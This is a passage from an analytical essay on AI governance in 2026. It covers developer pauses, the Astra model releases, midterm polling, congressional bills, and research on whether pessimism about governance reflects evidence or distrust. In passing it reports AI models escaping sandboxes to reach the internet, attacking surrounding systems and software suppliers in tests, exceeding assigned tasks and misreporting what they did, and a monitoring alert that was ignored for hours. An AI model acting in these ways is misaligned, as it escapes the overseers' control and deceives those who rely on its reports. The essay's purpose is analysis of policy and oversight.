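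Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought even that was unrealistic. He proposed a narrow bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control, and said a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). In early December, Congress still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

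The EU took much longer than six months to pass its AI Act, so the fate of the June draft is weak evidence about whether Congress can regulate AI. The lack of any replacement for Biden's reporting duty is stronger evidence, because Congress and the president had almost two years to agree on one while models became far more capable.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

Developers acted faster than Congress. The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026. Most entries concern reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

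| Developer and date | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month | Over 10 percent of tasks had problems and returned only after repairs |
| OpenAI, after the July breach | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Restarted, with some smaller experiments still on hold |
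| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks | Tests and most training had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Resumed October 1 without internet access |
| OpenAI, September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced | Plans for release shelved |

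The companies gave up computing power and product work for these measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new product features. That effort began in April, before the summer's incidents, so Anthropic was responding partly to a danger it foresaw.

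The pauses were short, however. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, or about 122 days, 11 days of progress makes it only about 6 percent longer:

2^(11/122) ≈ 1.06

A short pause can still be useful if the company fixes what was wrong. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. But OpenAI itself decided when the fixes were good enough. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in its systems, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they said they had not verified OpenAI's reported fixes for those.

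OpenAI's September incident also tested a rule it had announced in August. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On September 20, a model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If that alert fell under the rule, staff took about five times as long as it allows. This was still much better than in the summer, when OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks.

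### The release of one Astra model and the shelving of the next

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety policy. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay the release (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). OpenAI could have kept this to itself, as the word "voluntarily" implies.

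OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and began releasing the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls it the company's most aligned model so far. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. But Mint reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two tests measured different behavior, so both results can be right, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident in Astra's alignment.

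OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). This is the best example of competent governance by a developer in 2026, because the company noticed the problem before release and gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks.

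But OpenAI could make that choice only because it had found the problem in testing. Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present" in the models that later broke into other organizations' systems. A company that relies on its own tests may release a dangerous model believing it is safe. No federal law would have required OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and a competitor with a similar model could have released it.

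### What voters said in November

In the elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. An NBC News exit poll asked how much AI and data centers had mattered in people's votes for Congress, and 56 percent of voters answered "crucial" (23 percent) or "major" (33 percent). The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes the question this way, but Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centers. It also reports that 76 percent would oppose a new data center in their community.

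A CBS News exit poll found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Most of those polled also thought AI did more harm than good (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). Restrictions on data centers or similar projects won in 40 of 41 local votes.

These figures are impressive for an issue that hardly featured in earlier elections, but they don't show that 56 percent of voters were worried about losing control of AI. A person who fears higher electricity bills and a person who fears extinction could both have answered "crucial". In an August survey of 1,000 American adults about data centers, 28 percent mentioned harm to the environment and 15 percent mentioned their quality of life. Only 13 percent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data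 Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

Other polls show that the concern goes beyond data centers. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". In an October survey, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, according to the National Law Review. These polls do not show that people would give up much to slow AI down.

Politicians noticed the anger before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development". He later announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centers, but an advocacy group found that it was still issuing some. Abbott lost the election despite the announcement. The case fits both Schubert's expectation that politicians will respond to public alarm and the pessimists' expectation that the response may be mostly for show.

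The restrictions on data centers could also target the wrong thing. A town that bans a data center protects its own water supply, but the company may train the same model in another state. Many bans might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer. That could help if the danger is having too little time to prepare, but it wouldn't make any particular model safer.

### What the new Congress could pass

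When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will be able to hold hearings and demand documents without any Republican votes.

Passing laws is much harder. Opponents can filibuster most bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to proceed, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump can also veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each house. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

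The main safety proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, to report safety incidents and accept independent audits. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use by emergency order if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

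In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. It would also require developers to disclose and audit their use of AI to build new models. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The revision should please Democrats who disliked the original, but overriding state laws was one of the bill's main attractions for Republicans and the industry. The changes may therefore make the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to get past a filibuster or veto.

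Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Their bill comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares would consider sufficient, though it would not apply to developers abroad. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, as California's SB 1047 would have done in 2024.

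Democrats disagree about how to proceed as well as about which bill to pass. Some want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own powers. The National Law Review predicts that attention will turn quickly to the 2028 presidential election, and says comprehensive legislation may not pass without a major AI incident. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, is more hopeful. She told the Associated Press that public engagement and aggressive state lawmaking had created "real dealmaking potential".

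### Weighing the record

Barnett and Schubert were right that AI would get much more attention as it became more capable. In 2023 mainly experts and a few governments worried about the danger, but by late 2026 it had become an election issue. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "a collective shrug" doesn't describe what happened after the Hugging Face breach. But some of the attention came from worries about water and electricity that people would have even if AI had no dangerous capabilities.

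Pessimists were right that binding federal rules wouldn't keep up with AI. The United States required developers to report safety tests in 2023, but it had no equivalent rule at the end of 2026, although developers said their models had become far more dangerous. Trump's opposition explains much of this, so the loss of the rule is weaker evidence about American institutions in general. Still, a system is fragile if one president can remove the only federal rule and then veto its replacement, even if another president would have kept it.

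Some of the most widely reported events don't help us choose between the two views. The White House accord fits both, since Schubert would expect a government to do something after a frightening summer and Soares would expect it to choose something easy. Companies would have had reasons to pause after a breach whether they cared about safety or only about their reputations. Congressional hearings don't help either, since they often come before a major law but also often lead to nothing.

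The state laws are more informative. Three states regulated a rich and fast-moving industry within about a year, which is evidence against the view that governments can't do so. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is likewise evidence against the view that competition always defeats caution. But neither is nearly enough if Yudkowsky is right about the danger, and Kokotajlo's proposals for publishing internal capabilities go well beyond what these laws require.

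Barnett's forecast that the United States would adopt sensible rules for uncovering deception before 2035 is still unresolved. California took a small step in that direction by requiring developers to report deception, but it doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI looked for deception in GPT-6.1 Astra even though no law required it to.

The absence of a federal law so far counts only slightly against him. Suppose Barnett puts the chance at 75 percent, the middle of his range of 60 to 90 percent, and a pessimist puts it at 20 percent. About 28 percent of the period between his forecast in November 2023 and 2035 has passed. If a law was equally likely to come at any time, the chances of seeing none by now were:

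0.25^0.28 ≈ 0.68 for Barnett and 0.80^0.28 ≈ 0.94 for the pessimist

The likelihood ratio is about 0.72, so someone who first thought the two were equally likely to be right should now give Barnett about a 42 percent chance. The change should be even smaller if, as Barnett expects, laws become more likely as AI improves, because he would then have expected few laws in the early years.

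## Does governance pessimism rest on evidence or on distrust of government?

The record since 2023 is mixed, so people's conclusions from it depend heavily on their earlier opinion of governments. Some pessimists based that opinion on evidence, such as the failure of COVID-19 testing. Others may simply distrust governments and expect them to fail at whatever they try.

### The general factor of doom

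A 2019 survey of climate experts gave Heninger the idea of a general factor of doom, an overall pessimism that determines people's answers to separate questions. Experts who expected severe damage from climate change and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering, such as deliberately cooling the planet. Heninger thought this was backwards, since people who expect a disaster and doubt the current remedy should be more willing to consider another. He guessed that the experts had first decided how bad things were overall and then answered each question to match.

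The experts may have had a better reason. Someone who thinks governments have failed to cut emissions may also doubt that they could safely run a program to cool the planet. Her view of institutions would then explain both answers, and the survey result alone can't rule this out.

Heninger suggested testing for a general factor by asking experts largely unrelated questions, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. The answers should be almost uncorrelated, so if experts who were gloomy about one also tended to be gloomy about the other, a general factor would be a likely explanation.

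Heninger listed nine such questions for AI. Seven are about the technology, including how soon AGI will arrive, how suddenly it will then improve, and how hard it is to teach an AI good values. The other two are about how hard it is to design good governance for research on AI capabilities, and how hard it is to implement and enforce it. He had a vague impression that many people's answers to the nine were correlated, but admitted, "I don't have any good evidence for this".

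Suppose each question had one gloomy and one hopeful answer, equally likely and independent of the rest. Only about one person in 256 would then give the same kind of answer to all nine:

2 / 2^9 = 2 / 512 ≈ 0.4 percent

A much higher share would show that the answers were connected, but the connection could still be rational. As Korzekwa pointed out, people can have good reasons to hold some pessimistic beliefs together. A general factor would have to produce more correlation than those reasons can explain, and people disagree about how much they can explain.

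Heninger spot-checked a few pairs of answers from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, and the paired answers didn't look correlated. But few of the respondents worked on AI safety, and none of the pairs he checked concerned governance. He proposed a survey that would ask AI safety researchers many more questions. He also wanted to know whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others.

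### What later studies measured

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found clusters of belief that look much like what Heninger had in mind. He emailed about 1,090 people who worked on AI, and 111 rated their agreement with nine statements. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People at the other end expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe.

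None of the nine statements concerned governments or other institutions, so the survey can't show whether pessimism about governance belongs to either cluster. It is also a poor measure of timelines. One statement was that AGI was too far away to worry about, but the main timing question was about when respondents wanted AGI built, not when they expected it. The clusters could also form without a general factor, because one belief can lead to another. For example, someone who thinks an AI would have no goals has reason to think it wouldn't resist being switched off.

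When Field let people write freely, some gave opinions about institutions. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another complained that the United States was copying the "incredibly stupid behavior of Europe" by restricting AI. Both distrusted powerful institutions, but they would probably have supported opposite policies.

An earlier study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, did measure beliefs about institutions. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics spent eight weeks discussing its risks. The skeptics included nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median skeptic at 0.12 percent.

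Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, with medians of 88 percent for the concerned and 90 percent for the skeptics, but how well society would respond was one of their four main disagreements. So people can agree that powerful AI is likely and still disagree about how well institutions will handle it. However, the concerned gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the skeptics gave 2450, so many skeptics were picturing institutions with centuries to adapt.

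The participants based their arguments about institutions partly on past experience. Skeptics said that governments usually regulate effectively and that greater alarm produces a more serious response. Concerned participants replied that efforts to control nuclear weapons and climate change had not done enough, and that regulation usually follows an incident instead of preventing it.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how likely particular policies were by 2030. The median concerned participant gave an 80 percent chance that the government would require developers to test AI models before deployment, while the median skeptic gave 10 percent. On a separate question about AI regulation, the concerned gave 36 percent and the skeptics 50 percent. So the participants who feared AI more did not consistently expect less from governments. The concerned group may have expected compulsory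 testing because they expected AI to become more alarming.

But the concerned participants don't seem to have thought that testing would be enough. Their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 21 percent whether or not testing became compulsory. They expected more from the measure in the regulation question, putting the risk at 18 percent if it passed and about 28 percent if it didn't. These estimates are hard to interpret, because a new law might both reduce the danger and be a sign that AI had become more dangerous.

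The study had only 22 participants, and the researchers chose them because they disagreed. It can't show how often pessimism about AI and pessimism about governments go together among experts in general, because sampling from the two extremes tends to make beliefs look more closely connected than they are.

Temperament may explain some people's views of AI. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of the American public, found that people who were lonelier, more neurotic or less comfortable with technology tended to view AI's large-scale effects less favorably. How lonely or sociable someone is has no bearing on what AI will do, so evidence is unlikely to account for the whole difference, but this gives no reason to think optimists are more objective than pessimists. The study also measured only attitudes to AI, and temperament might affect people's opinions of governments quite differently.

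### Did early writers on AI risk inherit a distrust of government?

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) criticized the AI safety community for expecting society to ignore the danger. A commenter called JWS offered a political explanation for this expectation. Much early writing on AI risk came from the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalist community, which grew up around LessWrong. JWS described that community as full of libertarians who were optimistic about technology and assumed that government "doesn't know what it's doing and won't do anything". He admitted this was an overly broad stereotype, but another commenter agreed that the community underrated governments.

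Barnett replied that he broadly shared those political leanings but that they had led him to expect the opposite, because he thought governments generally regulate frightening new technologies, though not always thoughtfully. He quoted an old complaint by Yudkowsky about "the many silent deaths of regulation", meaning people who die because a regulator held back something useful. A libertarian who believes this should expect governments to overregulate AI, so libertarianism alone can't explain why anyone expected them to do nothing.

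JWS's second explanation fills part of this gap. People who expected AI to become powerful very suddenly thought governments would get no warning, so they had little reason to consider what governments might do. This assumption is about the technology and doesn't depend on a person's politics.

Pessimism about governance also extends beyond libertarians. Many of the national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed thought the response to AI threats was too slow. They are more likely to have formed that opinion through their work than by reading LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed.

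Distrust of government can come from evidence. Someone who watched the long delay in approving Omegaven, or saw NIH suspend tuberculosis studies in the name of stopping dangerous virology, has reasons to expect poor decisions about AI. She may also be a libertarian, perhaps because of cases like these. We can't judge whether her reasons are good from her politics or her friends' politics.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from real events. Another commenter, SammyDMartin, described people who had seen by 2021 how much AI would change the world, watched governments do nothing, and concluded that governments were incapable. He thought they were making the fundamental attribution error, blaming character for behavior that circumstances explain. Officials may have done nothing because they hadn't yet understood a danger that seemed obvious to the people watching them.

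Suppose that a competent government that hasn't noticed a danger does nothing 95 percent of the time, and an incompetent one 99 percent of the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should raise the chance of incompetence only from 50 percent to 51 after seeing nothing happen:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Now suppose the government does understand the danger, and that a competent one would then do nothing only 20 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for an incompetent one. The same inaction raises the chance of incompetence to 80 percent:

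0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 0.80

Inaction in 2026 is stronger evidence against a government than inaction in 2021, because by 2026 officials had heard the warnings many times and had seen AI agents break into other organizations' systems.

### Distrust can lead to opposite conclusions

The economist John Cochrane has a low opinion of regulators, but he worries that they will regulate AI, not that they will neglect it. He argues that governments have rarely foreseen how a new technology would affect society, that regulated industries often capture their regulators, and that rules about what AI may communicate could become censorship. He would rather rely on competition and the rule of law.

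A person could accept all of this and still want a strict international pause on AI development. Governments need much less technical judgment to stop large training runs than to write detailed rules about what each model may do, so someone who doubts their judgment may prefer a pause. That person would disagree with Cochrane mainly about how dangerous AI is. JWS similarly thought that badly designed rules are a serious worry if AI is fairly easy to control and powerful AI is some way off, but hardly matter if a disaster is close.

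The American public also combines distrust with a desire for regulation. In the Stanford and Annenberg figures, 31 percent trust their government to regulate AI responsibly and 65 percent say it has done too little. The two polls asked different people, but if both describe the public accurately, even a complete overlap between the smaller group and the larger would leave 34 percent who want more regulation without being confident that the government will do it well:

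65 − 31 = 34

Some of these people may distrust the government but distrust AI companies even more. Others may have lost trust in the government because it hasn't regulated AI, in which case they are judging its performance. Pollsters who ask only whether people trust the government can't distinguish this judgment from a general dislike of politicians. They could learn more by questioning the same people before and after a new AI law to see whether their trust changes.

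### Why honest people can keep disagreeing

Imagine an optimist who puts the chance of a competent response to AI at 80 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 20. Both then see the same encouraging evidence, such as a well-designed testing law, and both agree that it is twice as likely if the response is going to be competent. The optimist should move to 89 percent and the pessimist to 33:

(0.8 × 2) / (0.8 × 2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.89

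(0.2 × 2) / (0.2 × 2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.33

The pessimist has fully accounted for the good news and still thinks failure is twice as likely as success. Becoming any more optimistic would be a mistake, though an observer might accuse him of overlooking the law. Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either person is biased.

With enough evidence, the two would agree. After four independent pieces of this strength, the pessimist would reach 80 percent, where the optimist started. After six, he would be at 94 percent and the optimist at 99.6. But AI governance rarely produces independent evidence. The three state laws of 2025 and 2026, for example, closely resemble each other, and a law copied from another state provides less new information than one written independently. So the two might still disagree when powerful AI arrives.

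They will agree even more slowly if they trust different experts. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if at least three of five named AI alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group would find this among the most informative events on the list, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all. After eight weeks the two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, but they had hardly moved closer together. The researchers thought this might be unsurprising because the participants had exchanged many arguments but received little new evidence about what AI would do.

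### How to tell evidence from attitude

Bias is easier to see in how someone treats new evidence than in the opinion they hold. A person whose pessimism rests on evidence should become less pessimistic when governments do better than she expected. Several of the concerned participants did. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates of the risk during the study, and none raised them. Three of the six cited how policymakers and the public had responded. One went from 60 percent to 30, partly because growing public concern made coordination or a slowdown more likely. Another went from 21 to 18 and admitted that regulation hadn't really been part of the original estimate. Schubert would expect that omission, but a person with a fixed distrust of government wouldn't have corrected it so readily.

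Optimists should become less optimistic after bad surprises. Biden's executive order was one of Barnett's main examples of a serious response, so anyone it had encouraged should have lost some confidence when Trump revoked it. Optimists can also overreact to good news. In November 2023, Britain's new AI Safety Institute said it aimed to develop tests for deception. SammyDMartin wrote that this came close to disproving the fear that superficial tests would satisfy people, but the institute had only announced an aim, and nobody yet knew how good the tests would be. Another commenter found that month's British summit worrying because governments hadn't even considered a moratorium.

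People can avoid explaining away whatever happens by writing down beforehand what would change their minds. Suppose Congress has a 60 percent chance of passing a testing law within two years if the response will be competent and a 30 percent chance if it won't. The table shows how each person should react.

| | Before | If the law passes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 89% | 70% |
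| Pessimist | 20% | 33% | 12.5% |

A pessimist who would dismiss a law as window dressing if it passed can't treat its absence as proof of failure, because the absence is evidence only if passage would have counted as evidence against his view. Likewise, an optimist who would celebrate the law has to lose some confidence if Congress doesn't pass it. The percentages for Congress shouldn't be guesses. Harrison Durland, who also commented on Barnett's essay, suggested collecting past cases to find out how often bursts of political talk lead to real action.

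These promises are not fully reliable, because people misjudge how they will react. Concerned participants often said particular policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet Rosenberg and colleagues found that a few of them lowered their forecasts substantially because of new political attention to AI. Researchers should therefore follow up and compare what people did with what they had said they would do.

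Another test is whether a pessimist judges governments by the same standard on matters other than AI. If she thinks regulators keep aircraft safe, she needs a reason why AI is different, such as speed or secrecy. If she thinks they fail at everything, researchers can check that opinion against accident rates and other records. Researchers could also describe to people an agency that issued a rule a year after its deadline, telling half that the rule concerned AI and half that it concerned food. If the AI group judged the agency more harshly, their opinion of AI would be affecting their opinion of the agency, unless they could explain why a year's delay matters more with AI.

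Optimists should face the same questions. Someone who points to the COVID-19 vaccines as proof of what governments can do must also count the diagnostic tests that didn't work. Anyone who thinks voluntary promises are enough to make AI companies safe should say whether they would accept the same promises from a drug manufacturer.
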